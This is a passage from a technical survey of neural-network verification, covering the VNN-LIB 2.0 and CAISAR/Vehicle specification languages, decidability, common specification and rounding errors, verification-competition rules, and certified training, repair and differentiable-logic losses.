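Each line puts the operator before the two quantities it compares. Names beginning with X are inputs and those beginning with Y are outputs, numbered from zero, so X_0 is x₁. The last line negates the property, because a VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample the verifier should look for. The counterexample found earlier, (1, 1), makes all five lines true.

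The network itself is in a separate file in ONNX, a format for moving trained networks between programs.

Roy and colleagues identify four defects in this version. It has no formal syntax, so developers had to guess which files were valid, and their verifiers ended up accepting incompatible variants. It covers only one network with one input and one output, which is why comparing two inputs requires merged files. It has no types, so a file does not indicate whether X_0 stands for a real number or for one of the finitely many numbers that fit in 32 bits. It has no semantics, that is, no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem, so nobody can prove that a verifier solves the right problem.

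Some benchmark designers worked around the limits of VNN-LIB by changing their networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the taxiway benchmark, whose postcondition refers to the inputs, uses added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. A power-grid benchmark needed sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so its designers built that calculation into the network. In both cases, part of the specification moved into the network file, where someone who reads only the specification file will not see it.

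VNN-LIB files are also long. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of robustness around one image for a network with 792 inputs and 10 classes, which takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Most of those lines are the 1,584 input bounds, two for each input.

### A monotonicity query in VNN-LIB 2.0

Version 2.0 adds declarations, which name the networks and describe their inputs and outputs. The following query looks for a violation of monotonicity in the same two-input network, a case where x₁ rises, x₂ stays the same and the output falls. The first line, which gives the language version, is omitted.

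```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input low float32 [2])
  (declare-output ylow float32 [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input high float32 [2])
  (declare-output yhigh float32 [1]))

(assert (>= low[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= low[0] high[0]))
(assert (<= high[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= low[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= low[1] 1.0))
(assert (== low[1] high[1]))
(assert (> ylow[0] yhigh[0]))
```

The number in square brackets after a type is the size of the array, so "low" holds two numbers, low[0] and low[1]. The line "equal-to f" means that f and g are the same network file, so a verifier can share bounds between them.

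To compare a network before and after retraining, the writer would use "isomorphic-to" instead, which also allows the two networks to use different number types. But the typing rules require both sides of a comparison to have the same type, so a query cannot directly compare a 32-bit output with a 16-bit one.

A writer can also refer to a value inside the network with "declare-hidden", for instance to limit the code that the first half of a network passes to the second half. The declaration must include the value's name in the ONNX file, so developers may have to update it when they export the network again. The rest of a query deliberately doesn't depend on names in that file, to avoid such rewriting.

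A type checker rejects some mistakes before verification begins. It would reject low[2], because "low" has only two entries, and it should reject a comparison between a whole-number input and 0.5. Version 2.0 also supports networks with several inputs or outputs, such as a network that takes an image and data about it. It still has no sines or cosines, so the power-grid workaround is still needed.

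### Separating the language from the network format

A specification has an exact meaning only if the network file has one too. The ONNX file format has no formal semantics, and it keeps changing. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the official ONNX documentation described convolution, a basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence with no formula.

Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB 2.0 relative to a "network theory", which lists everything a network format has to supply: its number types, a way to refer to values inside a network, the function each network computes, and the meaning of operations such as addition and comparison. If a new version of ONNX adds a number type, the network theory changes but VNN-LIB does not. They also formalised the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda to check that it is consistent.

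The network theory shows exactly where ONNX lacks semantics but does not supply them, so anyone who proves a verifier correct must still assume what each ONNX operation does. A working group has been writing semantics for part of ONNX since 2024, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

Many verifiers treat a network as a function over the real numbers, although the deployed network rounds the result of every operation. Roy and colleagues introduced a special type called "real" instead of declaring these verifiers non-compliant. If the writer of the monotonicity query replaces every "float32" with "real", the query explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding, and the writer accepts that the result may not hold for the deployed network.

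The 2026 competition widely adopted version 2.0 for its benchmark files. Ladner and colleagues list 24 benchmarks in the main track, all available in both versions, and six in the extended track, four of them available only in version 2.0. Verifiers fell back on the 1.0 file whenever they met something they did not recognise, so the main track is weak evidence that they can handle 2.0. The extended track is better evidence. α,β-CROWN got the top score on all six benchmarks there, and Vibecheck earned 574 of the 600 available points. Although the new standard comes with parsers, the developer of the tool Agate wrote a separate one, which could not yet read "<" or ">". The organisers want to move entirely to version 2.0 next year.

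### The same property in CAISAR and Vehicle

VNN-LIB 2.0 still has no "for all" quantifier. A query can only describe a counterexample, so someone has to negate the property before writing the query. In CAISAR and Vehicle, the engineer writes the property itself.

Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both tools, compare them on the robustness of a network that reads handwritten digits. Shortened, the property in Vehicle is:

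```
robust : Image -> Label -> Bool
robust image label = forall p .
  small p and valid (image + p) => wins (image + p) label
```

In CAISAR it is:

```
predicate robust (m: model) (e: FeatureVector.t)
                 (l: Label.t) (eps: t) =
  forall e2: FeatureVector.t.
    has_length e2 (length e) ->
    valid e2 ->
    small (e2 - e) eps ->
    wins m e2 l
```

The definitions of "small", "valid" and "wins" are omitted here. A perturbation is small if it changes no pixel by more than ε, an image is valid if its pixels are in the allowed range, and a label wins if it gets the highest score. Both versions require the correct label to win for every valid image close to the given one. The Vehicle version adds a perturbation p to the image, while the CAISAR version uses e2 for the perturbed image itself.

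Vehicle and CAISAR handle image size differently. Vehicle's Image type is an array of 28 by 28 numbers, so the compiler reports an error if someone adds a perturbation of a different size. CAISAR's types do not include sizes, so its specification needs the extra condition "has_length". Cordeiro and colleagues consider this a weakness, since types that included the size could prevent common runtime errors.

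CAISAR and Vehicle can both apply a robustness property to a collection of images without copying the images into the specification. Engineers need this because they usually specify robustness around each image they have. A CAISAR specification reads the network and the images from named files. A Vehicle specification declares only their types, and the user supplies the files when compiling. Vehicle can infer the number of images from the file, and the result is a list of true-or-false values, one for each image.

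CAISAR translates its specifications into WhyML, an existing language for program verification, and then into VNN-LIB, so it can use all the leading verifiers. Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers and cannot make several work together, but it compiles a specification into a training objective and exports verified results to Agda, where an engineer can use them in a proof about a larger system. CAISAR is therefore the better choice for trying several verifiers on a difficult property, and Vehicle for proving something about the whole system.

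### Which questions an algorithm can settle

A more expressive language is less useful if no algorithm can answer the questions written in it. Bollig studies this with a logic that contains linear inequalities, "and", "or", "not", "for all", "there exists", and statements of the form f(x) = y, where f is a network. One can write, for example, that a network can produce every possible output:

for all y there exists x: f(x) = y

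This is outside VNN-LIB because "there exists" follows "for all". But for ReLU networks, Bollig shows that the whole logic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine the truth of any statement in it. The proof first removes the networks. The equation y = ReLU(z) says the same as

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)

so a formula without any networks can describe every layer. What remains is ordinary linear arithmetic over the real numbers, which was already known to be decidable. Bollig's proof of this writes real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and builds a simple machine that accepts exactly the strings that make the formula true. The algorithm then checks whether the machine accepts anything.

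The logic is decidable, but deciding a statement in it can take a long time. Even the part that uses only "there exists", which covers most of the properties that verifiers check, is NP-complete.

The logic stays decidable if formulas can multiply two variables, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski. If networks can also use the sigmoid and tanh, two common S-shaped activation functions, and a logarithmic version of the ReLU, which returns ln(1 + x) for positive x, then formulas can express multiplication and the exponential function. Whether the logic is decidable then becomes equivalent to Tarski's question of whether the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. Bollig describes this question as unresolved, so the logic may still be decidable with these functions.

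Verification is undecidable for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep an internal state. Bollig proves that no algorithm can always determine whether some sequence, of any length, gets a score of at least one half. The proof shows that these networks can simulate probabilistic automata, simple machines that change state at random, for which the same question was already known to be undecidable. If the sequence has a maximum length, we can replace the recurrent network with a chain of copies of its layers, which makes the question decidable for networks with ReLUs.

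All of this concerns real numbers. A network of fixed size that runs on 32-bit numbers has finitely many inputs, so in principle a computer could try them all. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network could have up to 2^160 combinations of values, or about 10^48.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A verifier can answer a query correctly while the person who wrote it draws the wrong conclusion. The simplest way to cause this is to forget to negate the property. Suppose an engineer wants to prove y ≥ 3 for the two-input network, which is false for every input because the output never exceeds 2. The last line of the query should be the negation, y < 3, and the verifier would find a counterexample at once. If the engineer writes y ≥ 3 instead, no input satisfies the query, so the verifier answers "unsat" and the engineer takes this as a proof.

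Negation also turns "and" into "or". A digit classifier is right about a 7 if the score for 7 is higher than the other nine scores, so it is wrong if *any* of those nine is at least as high. But a verifier looks for an input that satisfies every assertion in a file. If the engineer writes nine separate assertions, the verifier looks for an image on which all nine other digits score at least as high as 7. An image that the network mistakes for a 9, with 7 in second place, does not satisfy all nine, so the verifier may wrongly report that a network with many such errors is robust.

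Mishandling equality can also cause errors. The two-input network satisfies y ≤ 2, but if the negation is written as y ≥ 2, the verifier returns (1, 1) as a counterexample, although the output there is exactly 2. CAISAR and Vehicle avoid these errors because their compilers negate the property.

A specification can have an empty precondition, meaning one that no input satisfies. Suppose an engineer wants to describe an intruder almost directly behind an aircraft. Since the angles −π and π both mean "straight behind", the correct condition is θ ≥ 3.10 or θ ≤ −3.10. If the engineer writes the two inequalities as separate assertions, both must hold, which is impossible. The verifier will then prove any property, including contradictory ones. A simple test is to delete the assertions about the output and run the query again. The verifier should now find an input, and if it returns "unsat", the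 precondition is empty.

A wrong normalisation is harder to notice because the query still covers some inputs. For the car in the crosswind, the query should cover network inputs from 0.09375 to 0.90625. If a programmer applies the conversion (x + 4)/8 twice, the range becomes 0.512 to 0.613. Those inputs correspond to readings between 0.09 and 0.91 metres on one side of the road. If both readings are converted twice, the proof covers only a sixty-fourth of the intended combinations.

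Vehicle reduces this risk by generating the query but does not eliminate it. In the specification that Daggitt and colleagues published for the car, readings in metres and normalised readings have the same type, a list of two numbers. The type checker would therefore not detect a conversion applied twice.

### Properties that a constant network satisfies

A specification can also be correct as written but too weak to be useful, as the ACAS Xu properties show. Suppose a network ignores its inputs and always gives strong right a score of 0, clear-of-conflict 1, and the other three advisories 2. The network's advice is the advisory with the lowest score, so it always advises a strong right turn.

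This network satisfies properties 1 to 4. Its score for clear-of-conflict is below 1500 and never the highest, as properties 1 and 2 require, and never the lowest, as properties 3 and 4 require. Properties 5 to 10 apply to one network each, so at least 39 of the 45 networks could be replaced by this useless one without violating any property in the original study.

The properties still rule out real errors, but the example shows how much they leave to ordinary testing. Before verifying a trained network, an engineer can check the specification against a few constant networks, which give the same answer for every input. If one of them passes, the specification needs a property that requires a different answer for some inputs. Property 6 does this for one ACAS Xu network by requiring clear-of-conflict when the intruder is far away.

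### When rounding breaks a proof

The monotonicity query has different answers for "real" and "float32". Over the real numbers, the two-input network is monotonic, so the query has no solution. A 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits, and this is enough to change the answer. Let x₂ be 0.00000001 and compare two values of x₁:

| x₁ | x₁ + x₂ after rounding | x₁ − x₂ after rounding | Output | Exact output |
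|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 0.00000002 | 0 | 0.00000002 | 0.00000002 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00000002 |

In the second row, x₂ is too small to change a number as large as 1, so it disappears from both the sum and the difference. The output falls from 0.00000002 to 0 as x₁ rises, which violates monotonicity. A verifier that reasons over the real numbers would correctly prove the "real" query, yet the network violates the property when it runs.

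An error this small rarely matters, but it can when the system decides by comparing two nearly equal outputs. One solution is to allow a margin. Rounding errors in this network add up to less than a millionth, so the proof over the real numbers guarantees that the computed output never falls by more than that. In a large network, errors accumulate over many layers, and choosing a margin requires a bound on their total. Alternatively, the verifier can account for rounding. PyRAT's developers say that it does so on ordinary processors, but they do not make this claim for graphics processors.

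### How the competition checks counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a competition. When a verifier reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on it to check that it violates the property. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed a constraint by a small tolerance, and Ladner and colleagues explain that this could change the property being checked. In the earlier example, where y ≤ 2 is true, a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs would let a verifier submit (1.0001, 1.0001), which gives 2.0002. The organisers might then have had to accept both this counterexample and another verifier's valid proof.

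The 2026 rules required a counterexample's input to satisfy the precondition exactly. The organisers then computed the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX networks. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any verifier that had reported a proof lost 150 points. If the output missed a violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample received full points, but the counterexample did not count against other verifiers' proofs.

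The input (1, 1) would fall into the second group for the property y ≤ 2, because its output is exactly 2. A verifier can therefore still earn points for "refuting" a true property, but a correct verifier no longer loses points as a result. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes the results reproducible, but a different program or processor might round differently and classify a borderline case the other way.

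Proofs have no comparable check. The organisers compare verifiers with one another and use some benchmarks with known answers. One consists of 100 logic puzzles turned into networks, half of which have a solution. In another, the designers hid counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods, so a verifier that reports a proof in those cases is wrong.

Such tests are even more useful now that language models write verifiers. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI tool Claude Code. It came second in the main track, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. Finding no errors on a few thousand instances doesn't prove that a verifier is correct, and the organisers eventually want to require verifiers to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

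## Retraining on counterexamples and on proved bounds

When a verifier finds a counterexample and the specification is right, the developer has to change the network. Developers usually retrain the network using what the verifier found, verify it again, and repeat until the verifier proves every property or they give up. Some methods train on individual counterexamples, others train on bounds that cover all inputs at once, and repair methods calculate new weights directly.

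### Why a perfect fit to the data is not enough

Networks frequently violate the properties people care about after ordinary training, as Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, point out. This can happen even when training goes perfectly. Take the earlier two-input network and give its first term an adjustable weight w:

y = w·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

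With w = 1 this is the original network, which satisfies property A (y ≥ 0) but violates property B (y ≤ 1.5), because its output at (1, 1) is 2. Suppose the training examples come from this function and all have x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.2. The outputs in the data are then at most 1.2, so the data satisfy property B. The network fits them perfectly, so the loss and its gradient are zero, and further training on such examples will not change w.

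Ordinary training minimises an average over examples, while a single violation anywhere makes a property false.

### Adding counterexamples to the data

The most direct remedy is to add the counterexample (1, 1) to the training data with an acceptable output. Suppose the developer picks 1.5, the largest output that property B allows. The squared error on this example is (2w − 1.5)². With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves w from 1 to 0.8, 0.76 and 0.752, and the output at (1, 1) falls from 2 to 1.6, 1.52 and 1.504. Each step removes four fifths of the excess, so the output approaches 1.5 without reaching it, and a verifier would keep finding the same counterexample. With a slightly lower target, such as 1.4, the output falls below 1.5.

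For photographs, somebody also has to supply the correct label. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, avoided this by generating the pictures, as in the emergency-brake study. They retrained squeezeDet, a network that marks the cars in a road scene, in four steps:

1. The generator picks values for 14 quantities, such as the background, the number and positions of the cars, and the brightness, and draws the scene.
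2. The detector marks the cars. The picture is a counterexample if precision (the share of its detections that are right) or recall (the share of the cars that it finds) is below 75%.
3. Half of the counterexamples go into the training data, and the other half become a new test set.
4. The developer retrains the detector and starts again.

The original detector had precision and recall of about 98% on 750 ordinary test pictures, but its precision was only 37% on one set of counterexamples that the generator found. Adding 750 counterexamples to the 1,500 training pictures raised precision on test sets of counterexamples by an average of 14 to 16 percentage points. Standard data augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing pictures, raised it by 5 percentage points.

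Dreossi and colleagues also recorded the features of every counterexample in an "error table", which revealed patterns such as missed white cars driving away on forest roads. When they steered the generator towards these patterns, it found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. *VERIFAI* (2019) later built both techniques into a toolkit.

This method is the most flexible of the four because it accepts any requirement that a program can test on a generated input, but it guarantees nothing. The first three rounds took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the team stopped the fourth after more than 50. Dreossi and colleagues treat this growing difficulty as an informal measure of assurance, though it covers only scenes the generator can produce from 35 backgrounds and 36 car models.

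Their third round of retraining also made the detectors less precise on counterexamples from the first round. After the second round, the best detector had a precision of 86% on the held-out first-round counterexamples. In the third round, they trained four detectors with different amounts of new counterexamples. The best of the four reached 84% on the same first-round pictures, and the others reached only 71% to 75%. All four stayed above 98% on the original test set, so testing on that set alone would have missed the decline.

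### Searching for the worst input at every step

Adversarial training moves the search for bad inputs inside the training process. It chooses the weights that minimise

the average over examples (x, y) of max loss(f(x′), y), where x′ ranges over all inputs within ε of x

For each batch of examples, the program searches near each x for the x′ with the highest loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the inputs it found.

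The usual search method is projected gradient descent. It computes how the loss changes with each input number, then moves each number by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss. If a number leaves the allowed range, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed value. For example, we can search for violations of property B in the original network by starting at (0.5, 0.7) with steps of 0.2. The search goes to (0.7, 0.9), then (0.9, 1), then (1, 1), where the output is 2.

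The search can also miss a violation. With w = 0.6, property A is false, because the output at (1, 0) is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. A search for low outputs that starts at (0.7, 0.3) goes to (0.9, 0.1) and then to (1, 0), where it finds the violation. One that starts at (0.3, 0.5) goes to (0.1, 0.3), (0, 0.1) and (0, 0), where the output is 0. It stays there because software conventionally treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero. Starting from several random points makes such failures less likely but cannot rule them out.

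The adversarial loss is therefore never larger than the true worst-case loss and may be much smaller. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that adversarially trained networks usually resist known attacks well, but that stronger attacks have broken such defences before. Verifiers also cannot prove these networks robust in a feasible time. When the paper was written, the best networks withstood attacks of radius 4/255 on 57.70% of pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The best proved figure was 9.54%, even with shrunken pictures and a radius of only 1/255. The paper's methods raised that figure to 13.30%.

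Standard adversarial training works only for local robustness, with the same radius for every input number. This suits images better than text, because the neighbourhood of one encoded sentence may contain no other real sentence. Flinkow and colleagues extend the search for counterexamples to boxes that have separate limits for each input and need not surround any training example. The precondition of an ACAS Xu property is such a box. The postcondition then needs its own loss, which a differentiable logic can provide by translating the formula.

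### Training on proved bounds

Instead of searching for counterexamples, certified training computes a sound bound on the worst case, so it cannot miss a violation. It then trains the network to improve that bound. The bound usually comes from interval arithmetic, a method called interval bound propagation (IBP).

In the two-input network, x₁ + x₂ is at most 2 and the second term is at least 0, so the interval upper bound on y is 2w. A suitable loss for property B is

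max(0, 2w − 1.5)

which is zero once the bound is low enough. Its gradient is 2 while the bound exceeds 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 0.8, and then to 0.6. The bound is now 1.2, so the calculation that guided the training also proves property B.

But property A fails at (1, 0) when w = 0.6. The original network satisfied A, and retraining broke it because the loss contained only B. Property A requires w ≥ 1 at (1, 0) and B requires w ≤ 0.75 at (1, 1), so no value of w satisfies both, and retraining for A alone would break B again. A loop that checks only the latest failure could alternate between the two forever. Proofs about the old weights do not carry over to the new ones, so the developer has to verify every property again after each retraining, including those the retraining did not target.

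For a classifier, the calculation uses margins, each of which is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. If the lower bound on every margin is positive for all pictures within ε of a given one, the network classifies all of them correctly. The training loss is the ordinary loss computed from these lower bounds. Developers usually start with ε at zero and raise it gradually, because training is otherwise unstable.

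Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds, so it may seem an odd choice. According to De Palma and colleagues, tighter bounds produce losses that are harder to minimise. Loose bounds have the opposite drawback: the resulting networks are easy to verify but less accurate. Recent methods therefore mix the two kinds of loss. The simplest mixture, MTL-IBP, is

loss = (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · interval loss

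The mixture is adversarial training at α = 0 and training on interval bounds alone at α = 1. The best setting depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, De Palma and colleagues found that the best compromise had α between 0.001 and 0.01 for radius 2/255, and around 0.5 for radius 8/255. Another mixture, SABR, searches for a bad input and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it.

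In the experiments, the settings that estimated the true worst-case loss most accurately were not generally the best. Overestimating the loss worked better at radius 2/255, and underestimating it worked better at 8/255. More accurate estimates therefore do not explain the success of such mixtures.

In principle, certified training can be used for any property whose worst violation the interval calculation can bound. Most published work concerns local robustness of image classifiers, although the learned controllers in the verification competition were also trained using a verifier or its bounds. Training does not guarantee robustness for images outside the training data, and with a mixed loss it may not guarantee robustness even for the training images. After training, a verifier must therefore prove robustness separately for each image.

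### What certified training costs

The 2026 competition includes a benchmark built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report each network's standard and certified accuracy on 10,000 test pictures, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Standard accuracy is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier α,β-CROWN also proved that no change within the radius alters the answer.

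| Pictures and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

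A radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a difference people can hardly see. Ordinary training has exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for about a decade, though with larger networks, so training for even this small guarantee lowers accuracy substantially. At 8/255, the normal network misclassifies 43% of the unaltered pictures.

Timeouts are nevertheless rarer at the larger radius. A likely reason is that training for a larger radius relies more on interval bounds, which makes the network easier to verify, but the competition report does not give α for each network.

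Width matters most at 2/255, where the wide network is 1.8 points more accurate and its certified accuracy is 5.8 points lower. But the verifier times out on too many pictures to tell which network is more robust. If the wide network were robust on every picture where the verifier timed out, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the normal network. At 8/255 width makes almost no difference, and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the wide network is slightly better on both measures.

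The 2,994 timeouts alone took about 830 hours of computing. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that researchers can save much of this time when they compare training methods. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours, and left the set of best compromises between the two accuracies unchanged. They recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising the time limit to verify a few more pictures.

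In 2023, De Palma and colleagues reported 80.11% standard accuracy and 63.24% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP at 2/255. The normal network in the table is about three points higher on both measures. At 8/255, standard accuracy has risen by almost four points since 2023, but certified accuracy has barely changed from 35.44%. SortNet, a network designed to be robust by construction, had already reached 40.39% certified accuracy in 2022.

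Published figures also overstate how well the methods perform, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings, such as α, by comparing results on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using separate pictures instead, every method they compared did worse on the test set. If the developers of the competition networks chose settings using the test set, the figures in the table are somewhat too high as well.

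### Editing weights with a guarantee

Repair starts from a finished network and looks for a small change to its weights that makes it satisfy the specification. Properties A and B conflicted because only one weight could change, so let the second term have a weight too:

y = w·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − v·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The line x₁ = x₂ divides the square of inputs into two triangles. The output is linear within each, so its largest and smallest values lie at the corners. It is 0 at (0, 0), w − v at (1, 0), w at (0, 1) and 2w at (1, 1). Both properties therefore hold for every input exactly when

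0 ≤ w − v ≤ 1.5 and 0 ≤ 2w ≤ 1.5

If both weights start at w = v = 1, the smallest total change is to set each to 0.75. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds such solutions efficiently. The repaired network returns three quarters of the old output everywhere, including at inputs where the old output was acceptable.

This was easy because both weights are in the last layer. A change to an earlier weight can also change which ReLUs are active, and the constraints are then no longer linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) point out in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that repairing even a single layer is NP-hard in general. They avoid this with "decoupled" networks, which use the original weights to determine which linear piece of each activation function applies and a second, editable set of weights to compute the values. The output then depends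 linearly on the weights of the edited layer.

Their method has two versions. The first takes a finite list of inputs with desired outputs and guarantees the correct output for all of them, provided that some change to the chosen layer can achieve this. The second covers whole regions with flat sides, using the corners of each linear piece as above, but a network can have a vast number of pieces. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) describes the approach as limited to two-dimensional input spaces, whereas ACAS Xu has five inputs.

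Boetius and colleagues study a more general method that turns the verify-retrain loop into an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ) subject to s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for all x that satisfy P

Here θ stands for all the weights, J measures how much the repair reduces performance, and s is at least zero exactly when the output satisfies the postcondition. The problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each allowed input, so the algorithm starts with none, uses a verifier to find a counterexample, adds the constraint for that input, solves the problem again and repeats. Every later solution has to satisfy the constraints already added, whereas training with data augmentation may get an old counterexample wrong in order to fit other examples, as happened with the car detector. If there are several properties, the algorithm adds constraints for each one and verifies each property separately.

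If this loop stops with a proof, the network satisfies the specification, but the loop may never stop. Boetius and colleagues give a small example. Let f(x) = θ − x, and require f(x) ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1, with θ as close to zero as possible. The answer is θ = 1. Starting from θ = 0, a verifier might return the counterexample 1/6, so the repair sets θ to 1/6. The next valid counterexamples could be 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, continuing towards 1/2, and θ would never reach 1/2. A verifier that always returns the worst violation would return x = 1 immediately, and the first repair would succeed.

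When the loop uses the worst violations as counterexamples, they proved that it always stops for linear models and single ReLU neurons, given linear specifications. They also constructed networks with an unlimited input range for which it may run forever. Whether it always stops for networks with bounded inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, remained open.

In experiments on the ACAS Xu networks and a digit classifier, repair was usually faster with any counterexample than with the worst violation. Accepting any counterexample often took more rounds, but finding the worst violation took more time than it saved. Some repairs failed with either kind of verifier. A failed repair may also mean that the model is too simple for its specification. For the linear models in a database index, a direct calculation replaced the loop, and it finds a solution whenever one exists. Afterwards, 72% of the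 models met the specification under the stricter of two error limits, compared with 58% and 30% for two earlier methods. No choice of weights would have met it for the other 28%.

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) extend repair to fairness in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. They use interval bounds to push a network towards the same decision for all inputs in a set around each person. They guarantee the repair and report that, in the best results across four data sets, fairness generalises to 95.93% of a full data set and 93.16% of the whole input space. Part of the input space is still not treated fairly, so these results do not establish individual fairness for every pair of applicants.

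### Are provable networks less useful?

A serious objection to training against a verifier is that it rewards networks for being easy to analyse, and a network can become easy to analyse by doing less. The two-weight network shows how. Its interval lower bound is −v, although the output is never negative when w = v = 1. Training on that bound for property A, with a step size of 0.1, lowers v from 1 to 0 in ten steps. Training for B lowers w to 0.6 as before. What remains is

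y = 0.6(x₁ + x₂)

Interval arithmetic proves both properties of this network at once. But the network's output no longer depends on which input is larger, and at (1, 0) it has risen from 0 to 0.6. The repair with w = v = 0.75 also satisfies both properties and leaves that output at 0, but the proof requires the split into two triangles. Retraining on the loose bound removed a part of the network that the properties allowed.

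Real networks seem to behave similarly. De Palma and colleagues found that standard accuracy falls steadily as α rises. *CTBENCH* (2024), a systematic comparison of certified training methods, found that the resulting networks have fewer active units and share many of their mistakes. It also found that reducing this kind of simplification is crucial, especially at large radii.

Part of the lost accuracy comes from training for robustness, since adversarial training also lowers accuracy and does not use a verifier's bounds. Another part came from poor tuning. Kaulen and colleagues raised the standard accuracy of one older method at 2/255 by nearly six points over the best published results. The *CTBENCH* comparison also found signs that certified training can improve performance on images unlike the training data.

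On present figures, the objection holds for image classifiers at large radii, since few people would accept a classifier that is wrong on 43% of ordinary pictures in exchange for proofs about another 35%. The objection is much weaker for small controllers such as the one for the simplified quadrotor, because the proved property, bringing the aircraft to a target state, is most of the controller's job.

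## Turning a logical specification into a training loss

Gradient descent needs a number that falls as the network improves, but a specification is either true or false. For a single inequality such as property B (y ≤ 1.5), the amount by which the output exceeds the limit works well as the loss. Most postconditions join several inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", so we also need to choose how to combine their values. A differentiable logic is a fixed set of rules that gives each inequality a value and each connective a formula, so a program can translate a long specification piece by piece.

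### From a formula to a number

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, presented one of the first such logics made for neural networks, also called DL2. Every DL2 loss is zero or positive, and zero means "true". The inequality a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. This works because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are, while a product is zero if at least one of them is. Properties A and B of the two-input network together become

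0 ≤ y and y ≤ 1.5 → max(−y, 0) + max(y − 1.5, 0)

An output of 2 gives a loss of 0.5, an output of −0.4 gives 0.4, and every output from 0 to 1.5 gives zero.

ACAS Xu property 3 requires an "or". Clear-of-conflict must not have the lowest score, so (ignoring ties) at least one of the other four advisories, no matter which, must score no higher. Suppose clear-of-conflict scores 1 and the others score 1.2, 1.5, 3 and 4. The differences are 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 3, and the loss is their product, 0.6. The gradient with respect to the other four scores is 3, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Gradient descent therefore raises the clear-of-conflict score and, among the other four, mostly lowers whichever is already closest to it.

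DL2 has no loss formula for "not", so the translator moves each "not" inwards until it reaches an inequality, and then reverses the inequality. For example, "not (a ≤ b and c ≤ d)" becomes "b < a or d < c".

An inequality can use any quantity that the program can differentiate. For example, CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 classes, splits people into several classes, such as "baby", "boy" and "woman". Fischer and colleagues add up the probabilities of these classes and require the total to be either very small or very large. This penalises a network for dividing its probability between "boy" and "bicycle", but not for dividing it between "boy" and "man".

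### The training objective

Developers add the logical loss to the ordinary one. They choose the weights that minimise

the average over examples (x̂, ŷ) of L(f(x̂), ŷ) + λ · max ⟦φ⟧(f(x), ŷ), where x ranges over a region

Here L is the prediction loss, ⟦φ⟧ is the translated postcondition, and λ sets the weight of the specification. The region is often a small box around x̂. Projected gradient descent searches this region for the worst x but is not guaranteed to find it.

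Fischer and colleagues search for counterexamples to a property by minimising the DL2 loss of its negation. Suppose the current input gives y = 1.2, so property B (y ≤ 1.5) holds. The loss for B is zero and stays zero under small changes to the input, so it can't guide the search. The negation, y > 1.5, has a loss of 0.3, and reducing that loss leads the search towards larger outputs.

The precondition defines the region to search and is not part of the loss. Fischer and colleagues found that the search works badly when it has to balance a distance between inputs against a score, because the two can differ greatly in size and the search then improves only one.

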